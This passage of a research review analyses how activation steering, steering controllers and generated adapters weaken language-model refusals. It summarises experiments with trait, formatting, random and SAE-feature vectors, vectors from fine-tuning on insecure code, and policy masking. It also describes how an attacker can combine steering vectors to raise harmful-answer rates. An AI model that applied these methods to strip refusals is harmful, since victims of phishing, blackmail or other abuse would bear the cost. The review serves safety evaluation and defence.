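The change, α(v·r), doesn't depend on h. It equals the length of the edit times the cosine of the angle between the edit and r.

If a harmful request's activation had a projection of 3.0 onto r and the model's refusal threshold were 1.5, the model would refuse. An edit of length 10 with a cosine of −0.2 to r would lower the projection by 2.0, to 1.0, and the model would answer. This edit is nearly perpendicular to r, at an angle of about 102 degrees, so almost all of it could affect something else, such as making the tone cheerful. Because the edit is long, its small component opposite to r is still enough to bring the projection below the threshold.

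With a cosine of +0.2, the same edit would raise the projection by 2.0. A harmless request that started at 0.5 would then reach 2.5, and the model would refuse it. If this argument is right, some harmless edits will make models refuse too much.

On this account, edits and disguised requests should also reinforce each other. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string of characters that gets a small Qwen model to answer a harmful request, and found that it strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Suppose a disguise lowers the projection onto that direction from 3.0 to 2.0, and an edit lowers it by another 0.7. Neither is enough alone to prevent refusal, but together they lower the projection to 1.3, below the refusal threshold. An edit that looks safe in tests with plainly worded requests could therefore still lead the model to answer disguised ones.

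A random edit should have almost no effect by this route. In a space of d dimensions, the expected absolute cosine between a random direction and r is about √(2/πd). This is about 0.013 for the larger Gemma-2 model, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions. A random edit of length 10 would therefore change the projection by only about 0.13, and would be equally likely to raise or lower it. It would typically have to be over 100 units long to move the example request across the threshold. A cosine of −0.2 is about 12 standard deviations from the average for a random direction, so an edit with that much overlap almost certainly didn't arise by chance.

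Having more refusal directions makes little difference. If refusal used five directions, a random edit of length 10 would have a component of about 0.37 in the space they span, still well below the 1.5 needed.

Nevertheless, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that random edits can weaken refusals. This effect needs another explanation, such as general disruption of the later layers. Gu and colleagues matched the mean and spread of each random edit to those of the activation it changed, which makes the edit as long as the activation. Noise that large could garble the signals that later layers use to recognise a harmful request. My guess is that refusal may suffer before fluency does because models learn to refuse late in training and from relatively few examples.

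The overlap argument also needs adjusting for several refusal directions. If the refusal score is a weighted sum of projections on r₁, r₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, an edit changes it by:

α(w₁ v·r₁ + w₂ v·r₂ + …)

Deleting the r₁ component from a steering vector removes only the first term, which is consistent with results from Li and colleagues. They found that a vector's cosine to the standard refusal direction predicted its effect on safety in five of six models, but removing the component along that direction typically reduced the effect by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that the vectors overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers convert the rest of the edit back into a shift along the standard one.

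### The first few tokens

The timing of an edit may matter as well as its direction, which the overlap argument covers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. If those tokens begin a refusal, the rest of the answer continues it, as fluent text would.

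Qi and colleagues' evidence comes partly from base models, which have had no refusal training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers start with an apology and "but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. The researchers also compared the predictions of chat models and their base versions at each token of harmful answers that another model had written. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

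Ordinary training would produce this pattern. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than partway through a harmful answer. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning that training could correct.

Xiong and colleagues put the hypothesis into a formula. For a request x and an answer y, with k standing for the length of the opening:

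P(y | x) = P(opening, tokens 1 to k | x) · P(rest of y | x, opening)

An activation edit can make harmful answers more common just by making the model less likely to open with a refusal. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 60% of the remaining cases. It then gives harmful answers 1.2% of the time. If an edit reduces refusal openings to 60%, that rate rises to 24%, even though the edit has not changed how the model continues after either kind of opening.

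This is why it matters whether an edit is present from the first token. If the edit starts after the model has begun to refuse, the model's tendency to continue coherently makes the refusal harder to stop. Most steering methods, including HyperSteer and FLAS, edit activations from the start. The hypothesis also applies to weight changes, such as adapters. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

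The evidence is mixed on whether steering mainly affects the start of an answer. Xiong and colleagues compared the predictions of steered and unsteered models on the same written answers and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. Gu and colleagues used random edits and found that the difference kept growing through the answer, and that attack success rose with answer length. The two measurements aren't equivalent, because Gu and colleagues compared separate runs, in which the texts can diverge. Their result still suggests that an edit applied throughout the answer can do further damage after the opening.

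Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes "the first few tokens" harder to define. In six such Qwen models, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* locates the strongest refusal activity at the start of the answer, after the reasoning. Training can also move the decision to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but its own method trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before responding. The effects of that training are spread over the assessment and peak around the decision. To weaken refusals in such a model, an edit would have to change the decision, not just the opening words.

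### What the theory predicts for controllers

Some controllers, like HyperSteer, are trained only on harmless concepts. Their training loss rewards edits that make the target model write a given answer to a harmless request. In the toy model, such a request has a projection of around 0.5, well below the threshold. An edit that lowers the projection to −1.5 leaves the model answering as before, so the loss barely penalises it. An edit that raises it to 2.5 makes the model refuse, which the loss penalises heavily. Training therefore limits how far edits can push towards refusal but hardly limits how far they can push away from it.

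The theory thus predicts that some harmless steering prompts will cause such a controller to weaken refusals, and that weakening will be more common than strengthening. The effect should grow with steering strength and show up first on disguised requests. FLAS may be less prone to this, because its training penalises edits that move activations in the same direction for different concepts.

The theory is much less useful for predicting what happens when someone explicitly asks a controller to stop the target model from refusing. An edit with a large negative overlap with the refusal direction would stop the refusals, but only testing can show whether the controller can produce one. If its training included no examples involving refusal, its edits may not cover that direction well, or it may not connect the request with that direction.

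For most controllers, a provider can't calculate the edit's overlap with the refusal direction r in advance. A fixed vector has one overlap with r, which the provider can compute once. But HyperSteer's vector varies with the user prompt, so its overlap with r can differ between a harmless request and a harmful one. Measuring the overlap only on harmless prompts could therefore miss edits that weaken refusal on harmful ones.

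FLAS's curved edits can change the projection by a different amount at each step. For example, three steps might change it by −1.0, −0.5 and +0.3, for a total of −1.2, while multiplying the first step by three would predict −3.0. Doubling the flow time may therefore not double the effect, and could even reverse it. With UniSteer at high strength, the new projection depends mostly on the target description. An adapter changes many layers at once, by amounts that depend on the input.

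In all these cases a researcher can still test the overlap account, by running the controller, subtracting the original activation from the edited one and computing the overlap of the difference with r. The test would use many steering prompts and compare each edit's overlap on harmful requests with the change in refusals. If edits with strongly negative overlap weakened refusals no more than equally long edits with no overlap, the account would be wrong for controllers, and general disruption would be the better explanation. A stricter test would remove the refusal components from each edit and restore its length. If refusals still fell just as much, the overlap would not be the cause.

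To test fairly whether an edit weakens refusal by overlapping with refusal directions, researchers must fix those directions beforehand, using other data. Otherwise anyone could explain away a failed prediction by supposing that the edit overlapped with an undiscovered direction. Li and Kasneci (2026) illustrate this problem in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. Removing the standard refusal direction from steering vectors helped only a little, whereas removing one they had trained for the purpose brought attack success rates close to or below their original level. This shows that a small part of a vector can cause most of the harm. But they chose the direction because removing it restored refusals, so its success can't independently confirm that the harm comes from overlap with refusal.

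Switching the edit on only after the answer has begun would test the early-token hypothesis. If refusals still failed as often as they do with the edit on from the start, the opening tokens would not decide the outcome.

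## Experiments with fixed steering vectors

Researchers can test much of this theory without a controller. They add a known vector to an open-weight model's activations, send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and compare its answers with those of the unedited model. The weights, requests and judge stay the same, so a clear difference in refusals must come from the vector. This shows the vector's effect in the models tested, but not whether a controller would ever produce a similar vector, because the researchers choose the direction and strength.

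Some of the vectors are meant to remove refusals, so their results are better evidence of what an attacker could achieve. Others serve unrelated purposes but can reduce refusals by accident, which is more relevant to what might go wrong with a controller trained only on harmless concepts.

### Personality traits and opinions

Li and colleagues tested vectors for traits and opinions, such as sycophancy, openness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, which they chose because none has an explicit link to refusal. They used six models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. They tested these on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests on subjects like harassment, disinformation and privacy violations, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. They sent each request both unmodified and with two simple prompt attacks, one that makes the model begin its answer with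 a set sentence and one that forbids apologies and refusals.

Qwen 14B showed the most striking result. It answered 4% of the harmful requests without steering or an attack, 42% with a vector for "self-awareness", and 80% with both that vector and a simple attack.

The 42% figure is unusual. On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change for Qwen 14B was 3.3 points. The table gives the average size of the change, up or down, over all vectors and strengths.

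| Model | Plain requests | Set-sentence attack | No-refusal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

In the three larger Qwen models, steering had several times more effect when the request came with an attack. This fits the prediction that edits and disguised requests reinforce each other.

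The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models answer more harmful requests, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs or opposing LGBTQ rights made them answer fewer. The largest increase in any condition was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

The decreases don't mean that steering improved the models' judgement. In the Qwen models, the anti-LGBTQ vector also caused many more refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector reduced them. Both vectors seem to have changed how readily the models refuse requests in general, rather than how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

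A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success much better than its name did. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how fast attack success changed as steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, then compared this rate with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The cosine accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in this rate between vectors in five models, but only 2% in Qwen 3B. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and fell with vectors that pointed along it.

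These percentages come from the set-sentence attack, where the effect was clearest, and the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. A straight line could fit nine points well by chance in one model, but this is unlikely to happen in five models out of six. The stronger reason for caution is that most of the effect remained after the researchers removed the overlapping component, so the cosine helps predict the effect but does not explain most of it.

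### Fewer needless refusals and tidier output

A developer might well want a vector that makes a model more helpful or its output easier for software to read. Xiong and colleagues built both kinds for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B without using any harmful requests. To make the models more helpful, they built a compliance vector by contrasting the activations for response openings that refuse 100 harmless instructions with those for openings that help. They built the formatting vector by measuring how activations change when a prompt asks for JSON, a standard format for structured data.

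Both vectors had the intended effect. On Gemma, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the formatting vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

Xiong and colleagues then sent the steered models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and scored the answers with the benchmark's own classifier, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. The compliance vector raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered from 2% to 38.5%. The unsteered model had refused only 2% of harmless requests, so the developer would have gained two answers per hundred harmless requests and lost more than 36 refusals per hundred harmful ones. The formatting vector raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered from 0% to 11.5%.

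The JSON result is better evidence that steering can weaken refusals by accident, because a preference for JSON is unrelated to refusal. The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so it was meant to suppress refusals, although it came from harmless instructions. It also suppressed refusals of harmful requests, which suggests that the models use much of the same machinery to refuse both kinds of request.

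Compliance steering doesn't always weaken refusals of plain harmful requests. *Safety Steering Amplifies Jailbreaks*, a summary by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, describes research on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With the steering vectors applied, the models made fewer needless refusals and still refused plain harmful requests, but they became less resistant to jailbreaks. As with the Qwen results, the main danger was the combination of steering and an attack.

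Xiong and colleagues tested that combination with three automated attacks, which keep rewriting a request until the model answers. The attacker in this experiment is an ordinary user who can't see or change the steering. The most effective of the attacks succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 88.75% with the formatting vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The other two attacks were weaker, and the researchers ran them on only 50 requests:

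| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| TAP | 20% | 26% | 34% |

A rise from 10% to 14% is two extra requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. But all four changes go in the same direction, and the results on the full 400 requests are much more reliable.

Xiong and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests in two dimensions, then drew a line between the two groups. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful requests across the line, and the formatting vector moved 58.2%. They interpret this as evidence that steering makes harmful requests look harmless to the model. The plot is weak evidence for this because t-SNE distorts distances and the model itself doesn't use the line. The two vectors also moved nearly the same share of requests across it, even though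 the compliance vector weakened refusals more. Their token-by-token comparison of steered and unsteered predictions is more direct evidence of what steering changes.

### Random directions and everyday concepts

If even a JSON vector can weaken refusals, perhaps almost any vector can. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this by steering Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in random directions. Without steering, the models refused all 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Random steering raised the rate of harmful answers to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

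The judge, Qwen3-8B, was instructed to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. When people checked 100 answers it had marked as harmful, they agreed with 94 of those judgments. Incoherent answers are therefore unlikely to explain the figures.

For their main test, Korznikov and colleagues chose moderate steering strengths that left the models' general abilities almost intact. Llama-3.1-8B lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors, it answered 4.6% of the harmful requests, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 3.8%. Llama's rate was highest for fraud and deception, at 13%, and only 0.1% for sexual content.

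The researchers also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. These entries are called features, and many respond to a concept that people can name, so developers often use them for steering. Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features tested on Llama-3.1-8B made the model answer at least one harmful request, and 353 of those made it answer at least five.

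The most effective features had harmless labels, including "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". The most effective one, for verbs like "might" and "could", broke 35 out of 100 refusals. Korznikov and colleagues also applied the brand-identity feature through a public steering service run by the company Goodfire, at its default settings. The steered Llama model wrote harmful text, including a phishing email and a blackmail message, usually after a note that the text was fictional or for educational purposes.

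It is less clear whether these features are more dangerous than random vectors. On a single request about making a bomb, with everything else equal, the features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors did. Over all 100 requests, both kinds produced harmful answers about 5% of the time on average on Llama, and slightly more random vectors than features broke at least five refusals (387 compared with 353). It is safest to assume that a feature's harmless label does not make steering with it any safer.

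Overlap with the refusal direction does not easily explain these results. Korznikov and colleagues computed the cosine between each of the 30 most harmful features and the refusal direction. The average was 0.027, close to what two unrelated directions would give, and the feature that broke 35 refusals had a cosine of 0.005. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that the cosine predicted most of the effect.

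Differences between the vectors may explain the conflict. Some of Li and colleagues' trait vectors overlap substantially with the refusal direction. The edits in *The Rogue Scalpel* were large relative to the activations they changed, so they could disrupt refusal without pointing against that direction. Korznikov and colleagues also examined only the most harmful features. Their result shows that harm doesn't require strong overlap with the refusal direction, but determining whether overlap makes the harm worse would require a comparison across all 1,000 features.

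The pattern of failures is further evidence against a single threshold. A feature that broke a refusal in one category was often hardly more likely than average to break one in another. Features that broke the most resistant categories had only a weak tendency to break the easier ones too. If every harmful vector worked by lowering the projection onto one refusal direction, they should all break the same refusals first, namely those for requests the model was closest to answering anyway.

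*Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives another reason why the cosine to one direction can mislead. In its analysis, features with many close neighbours in the SAE's dictionary crossed a refusal threshold at lower steering strengths than isolated ones. Steering along a feature's direction also activates its close neighbours, so it can affect refusal through them if they influence refusal.

Because the failures are scattered, developers need to test a vector on many harmful requests, since results on a handful reveal little about the rest. If a controller's edits have about the same norm as these random vectors, the random vectors' failure rates give a rough baseline for a controller that has learned neither to weaken nor to strengthen refusal.

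Korznikov and colleagues showed that an attacker can combine random vectors to raise the rate of harmful answers, about fourfold on average and from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3-7B. The attacker needs only a way to apply vectors and read the replies, without access to the model's weights or activations.

### Removing refusals on purpose

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of deliberate and accidental effects. The researchers used five steering methods to remove refusals, reduce factual errors or reduce social bias, then measured how each edit affected the models' other behaviors. The main models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. To test refusal, the researchers used harmful requests from SALAD-Bench and scored the answers with LlamaGuard-4, a safety classifier. Before steering, each model answered fewer than 5% of the requests.

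The results depended heavily on the method. One method deletes the refusal direction from the activations, and another resets the component along it to a typical value for non-refusals. Both got Llama and Qwen to answer more than half of the harmful requests, but neither reached that level on Gemma. The other three methods, which add a vector, removed few or no refusals. In three of the nine combinations of these methods with the main models, steering slightly increased the refusal rate.

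Adding a vector can still be harmful, since Xiong and colleagues removed many refusals that way. Siu and colleagues discarded any edit that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, which ruled out the more forceful edits. When they dropped this rule, steering removed more refusals, but its side effects often more than doubled. An attacker has little reason to follow such a rule, but a provider could impose one.

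Removing refusals also made the models more sycophantic, and they did more to keep users talking. Their performance on simple moral questions fell by up to 26%. Llama's answers became much more biased, but Qwen-2.5-7B's hardly changed, so removing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model more prejudiced or immoral in general. Reasoning performance changed by less than 2% in every case, which means a model steered in this way keeps most of the abilities that would make its harmful answers useful.

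The clearest harmful side effects came from a vector meant to make Llama-3.1-8B more faithful to the documents in its prompt. The steered model began to answer some harmful requests, became more biased, and did worse on moral questions. This happened even when the software applied the vector only to prompts that resembled the intended ones. Most successful attempts to reduce factual errors had few side effects, so this result is not typical.

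Siu and colleagues hypothesise that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so related behaviours share dimensions and an edit to one disturbs others. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis, and their measurements don't depend on it. However, the measurements can't be used to predict which behaviour a new vector will disturb.

### Vectors taken from a fine-tuned model

It is harder to tell deliberate from accidental loss when the vector comes from a model that learned something harmful but unrelated to the test. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a vector could transfer this effect to a model without fine-tuning it.

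The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 programming prompts. They used the average difference between the two models' activations as the steering vector, which they scaled up and added to the original model. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. An answer counted only if it was harmful and reasonably coherent. The unedited models gave such answers to fewer than 5% of the requests.

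| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

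The steered model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one in every case. This may be partly because scaling up the difference pushes the activations further than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned models also tended to include code in unrelated answers, and in most cases the steered models did this less.

Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations had a similar effect on Qwen3.5-27B, but vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not. This control shows that the harm depends on what the fine-tuning taught, and that copying a change from one model into another isn't enough to cause it.

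Both test sets consist of harmful requests, so the experiment mainly measures lost refusals. Emergent misalignment originally meant something broader, including hostile or deceptive answers to innocent questions. But lost refusals are the relevant result for misuse, because they show that a vector can remove many refusals even if it wasn't built from examples of refusal.

The share of coherent harmful answers depended heavily on steering strength. On Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 0.3% with weak steering to 37.4% at a moderate strength, then fell to 0% at the highest because only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent. Cao and colleagues report 12.8% in this test but 23.3% in their main results at the same nominal strength, so other settings must matter a good deal and the exact percentages deserve little weight.

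They conclude that steered models give more actionable answers than fine-tuned ones, but they base this on comparing examples. All five studies rely mainly on automated judges, which assess whether an answer is harmful and on topic, not whether its instructions would work. A generic phishing email is usable as it stands, but instructions for making a weapon may look convincing and still fail. The attack success rates therefore measure how often models fail to refuse, and are much less informative about how useful the answers would be to someone who wanted to cause harm.

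### Model size and family

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. In the Qwen family, the slope of the line relating a vector's cosine to its effect steepened from −125 at 7 billion parameters to −181 at 14 billion and −193 at 32 billion. But cosine doesn't measure a vector's length, and their method doesn't scale the vectors to a common length. If the vectors are longer relative to the refusal threshold in larger models, the slope would steepen even if the models were no more sensitive.

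Other results show no steady trend with model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share of harmful answers rose with size on StrongREJECT, but on HEx-PHI it was higher for the 9-billion-parameter model than for the 27-billion-parameter one. Korznikov and colleagues found that a combined random vector got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-70B 50.4% of the time, about twice the rate for single random vectors, so size alone didn't protect it. But on Qwen2.5-32B, the combined vector was less effective than single ones. Siu and colleagues tested Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the ranking of steering methods stayed much the same, although the strength of the effects varied.

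No model family is reliably robust either. The trait vectors hardly affected Llama-2-7B, with average changes below five points even under attack, but the model answered 95% of harmful requests when Xiong and colleagues combined their compliance vector with an automated attack. Gemma3-12B had the lowest rates of any steered model in the insecure-code experiment, and Gemma-2-2B resisted deliberate removal better than the other two main models in *SteeringSafety*. But the older Gemma-7B answered 93.5% of harmful requests under compliance steering and the same automated attack. The studies use different vectors, requests and judges, so their percentages can't be used to rank the families.

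All of these models are open-weight, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. None was specially trained to detect steering. Frontier models are more capable and have had more extensive safety training, which could make their refusals harder to disturb or could move the weak points elsewhere. The trends with model size are too inconsistent to extrapolate to frontier models. Only the developers of closed models could run the same experiments on them.

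## Safety tests of controllers prompted in plain language

Fixed-vector experiments can't show whether a controller would produce a harmful edit, because the researchers choose the vector. Direct tests of controllers are much rarer and mostly cover ordinary concepts, harmful personas and safety policies that an operator can switch off.

### Ordinary concepts

As part of SteerScope, Yang and colleagues tested whether HyperSteer and FLAS change refusals when the steering prompt is unrelated to refusal. They steered both Gemma-2 models towards 50 ordinary concepts, one at a time. At each steering strength, they sent 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests from JailbreakBench per concept, or 1,000 of each across the 50 concepts. They tried 14 strengths for HyperSteer and five for FLAS. Llama-3.1-8B judged which answers were unsafe and which harmless requests the model had refused.

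The comparison is well controlled. For a given concept, it tests every method on the same requests, and the methods include prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and a vector computed from randomly sorted examples. If steering towards legal terms made a model answer harmful requests more often, readers could check whether a prompt about legal terms had the same effect.

Yang and colleagues graph the jailbreak results but give no table of rates, and their written analysis doesn't discuss either controller's effect on refusals. Their average over eleven side effects can't replace those rates, because attack success is only one of the eleven. If it rose by 22 percentage points and nothing else changed, the average would rise by only 2 points.

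Even with exact rates, we would know little about the worst steering prompts, because each rate is an average over 50 concepts. If one concept made the model answer half of the harmful requests and the other 49 had no effect, the average would rise by only one point. Similarly, Li and colleagues' fixed "self-awareness" vector raised attack success by 38 points on a model whose average change was 3.3 points. Looking at each concept separately wouldn't help much, because 20 requests per concept are too few. An edit that made the model answer 10% of harmful requests would still produce no harmful answers in about 12% of 20-request tests.

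Steering can also lower the attack success rate by making answers less relevant. On harmless questions, FLAS reduced the smaller Gemma's relevance score by 0.67 points out of 2, and HyperSteer reduced it by 0.34. A model steered towards legal terminology might answer a request for a phishing email with a paragraph about contract law. A judge would rightly mark that answer as safe, although the model hasn't refused. The model would then look as safe as before, even if it no longer refused harmful requests.

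Yang and colleagues report that, on the larger Gemma, methods that did more damage on most other measures didn't tend to cause more false refusals, and sometimes caused fewer. This could mean that damaging edits make a model less likely to refuse anything, or that damaged answers are harder to recognise as refusals. The pattern covers all the steering methods together, so it isn't specific to controllers.

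The controllers had also trained on these 50 concepts, so the test is best suited to finding accidental side effects of familiar, harmless requests. It doesn't cover new or hostile steering prompts.

### Harmful personas

Shi and colleagues gave UniSteer openly harmful steering prompts for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which here means a tendency to make things up. For each trait, the steered model answered 20 questions ten times each. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait and, separately, for coherence. The table gives the average trait score across the three traits, leaving out answers with a coherence score of 40 or less. The fixed vector is the usual average difference between contrasting activations, and LoReFT is an older method that trains a separate edit for each trait.

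| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.4 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Fixed vector | 67.3 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| LoReFT | 20.8 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| UniSteer | 72.0 | 77.7 | 81.8 |

The paper doesn't report "evil" separately, but its averages limit what that score could be. If the three traits count equally, UniSteer's scores on Qwen2.5-7B add up to about 245. The other two traits can contribute at most 200, so "evil" must have scored at least 45. Without steering, the three scores added up to about 15, so "evil" scored no more than that. Steering therefore raised it by at least 30 points. The same reasoning gives a rise of at least 20 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no useful limit for Llama, whose unsteered average was higher.

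A plain-language request can therefore make a controller induce a harmful persona. But on Qwen2.5-7B, UniSteer beat the fixed vector by only about one point, so someone who already had suitable examples could have done almost as well with simple arithmetic. UniSteer's advantage on that model is convenience, since one trained network covers all three traits. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was also much more effective than the fixed vector.

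These scores come from settings that Shi and colleagues tuned separately for each model and benchmark. The coherence filter also removes failed answers from the average instead of counting them against the method, so a method that produced many incoherent answers could still score well. The controller's training data included persona examples labelled with phrases like "Be evil", so the test shows that the controller can carry out a request it was trained on, but is weaker evidence about harmful requests in general.

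A model with a high "evil" score can give a malicious opinion in answer to an innocent question and still refuse to help with a crime. Malicious opinions and a loss of refusals can also occur together, as Cao and colleagues found when they steered models with vectors taken from fine-tuning on insecure code. Shi and colleagues didn't test the "evil" model on a set of harmful requests, so their results don't show how many it would have answered.

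UniSteer might be able to affect refusals, because Shi and colleagues list refusal among the behaviours its training data covers. It may have learned to connect words about refusal with the activations that accompany refusal. But it learned those activations from the target model reading finished responses, and they may differ from the activations that lead the model to write a refusal itself.

### Switching safety policies off

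The most detailed safety results come from a controller built to make models safer. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) aims to let one model follow different safety policies for different customers. Its controller reads the policies and produces an adapter. Putting every policy in the prompt would make each request longer, and training a separate model for each combination would quickly become impractical, since n policies have 2^n combinations.

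The policies cover eight subjects, including privacy, misinformation, self-harm and crime, and a ninth tells the model to answer safe requests. The adapter is generated in three steps:

1. A frozen text encoder turns each policy into a list of numbers.
2. Attention layers combine these lists into one. The operator can switch off any policy by masking it, which means these layers ignore it.
3. A small network turns the combined list into an adapter, which every layer of the target model shares.

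To create training data, Pathmanathan and Huang sent harmful requests to the target model with different policies in its prompt. For each request, they collected four answers: with all the policies, with all except the relevant one, with only the relevant one, and with none. They first trained the controller to make the target model reproduce each answer without any policies in its own prompt, using a mask that turned on the same policies for the controller. In a second stage of preference training, the preferred answer was the one written with the relevant policy when that policy was on. They reversed the preference when it was off, so the controller learned to move the target model away from the answer that followed the policy.

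The target models were two small versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to write out their reasoning. The table shows the share of their answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, marked as safe. The requests weren't in the training data. Separate fine-tuning means training the target model itself to reason about the policies.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
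| Original model | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| All policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Separate fine-tuning on all policies | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Compliance2LoRA, all policies on | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| Compliance2LoRA, relevant policy off | 83.9% | 90.9% |

With all the policies on, the adapter made both models considerably safer, and on the smaller model it did better than either alternative. Pathmanathan and Huang don't report how often the adapted models refused harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from refusing too much.

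Switching off the relevant policy removed only part of the safety gain. On average, the 7B model stayed 10.9 percentage points above its original safety rate, and the 1.5B model stayed 13.1 points above.

This is expected given the training data. The target model wrote all the training answers, and when the relevant policy was missing from its prompt, the other policies were often still there. Copying those answers shouldn't make the model less safe than it was originally. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters have a similar limit because they also imitate the target model.

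The last row of the table comes from a training-data comparison that used only the first training stage. The preference stage could push the models further, because it rewards a larger gap between the preferred and rejected answers, not just closeness to the preferred one. The table therefore doesn't show how safe the fully trained version is with the relevant policy off.

Masking could also have taken a model below its original safety rate on one subject without this showing in the average. Self-harm makes up only 3.6% of the training data. If it has the same share of the test, a fall from 100% to zero in the safety rate on self-harm requests would lower the overall rate by only 3.6 points. Pathmanathan and Huang plot the results for each subject and report that masking had less effect on subjects such as violence, which they attribute to the original model's training to refuse such requests.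 If they are right, these adapters mostly remove the extra caution that the policies add and leave the original model's refusals in place.

Masking had a clearer effect on the models' reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang used a GPT model to count the reasoning traces that discussed each policy. When they switched off the misinformation and privacy policies on the 7B model, the count fell from 266 to 61 for misinformation and from 172 to 81 for privacy. The count for the sexual-content policy, which was still on, rose only from 97 to 100. The training data had no examples with two policies switched off together, so the controller had generalised to new combinations. But the effect wasn't always so selective, and switching off the privacy and sexual-content policies raised the count for misinformation from 266 to 359.

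Less discussion of a policy doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. In one published example, the researchers switched off the sexual-content and privacy policies and asked the 7B model to arrange a meeting for sex. It still refused, citing harassment and violence instead. In another, they asked for intimate details of a celebrity's drug addiction. With every policy on, the model refused, citing mainly the self-harm policy. With the misinformation and privacy policies off, it considered the self-harm policy again, found no conflict and answered. The policy a model cites may therefore not be the one that causes it to refuse.

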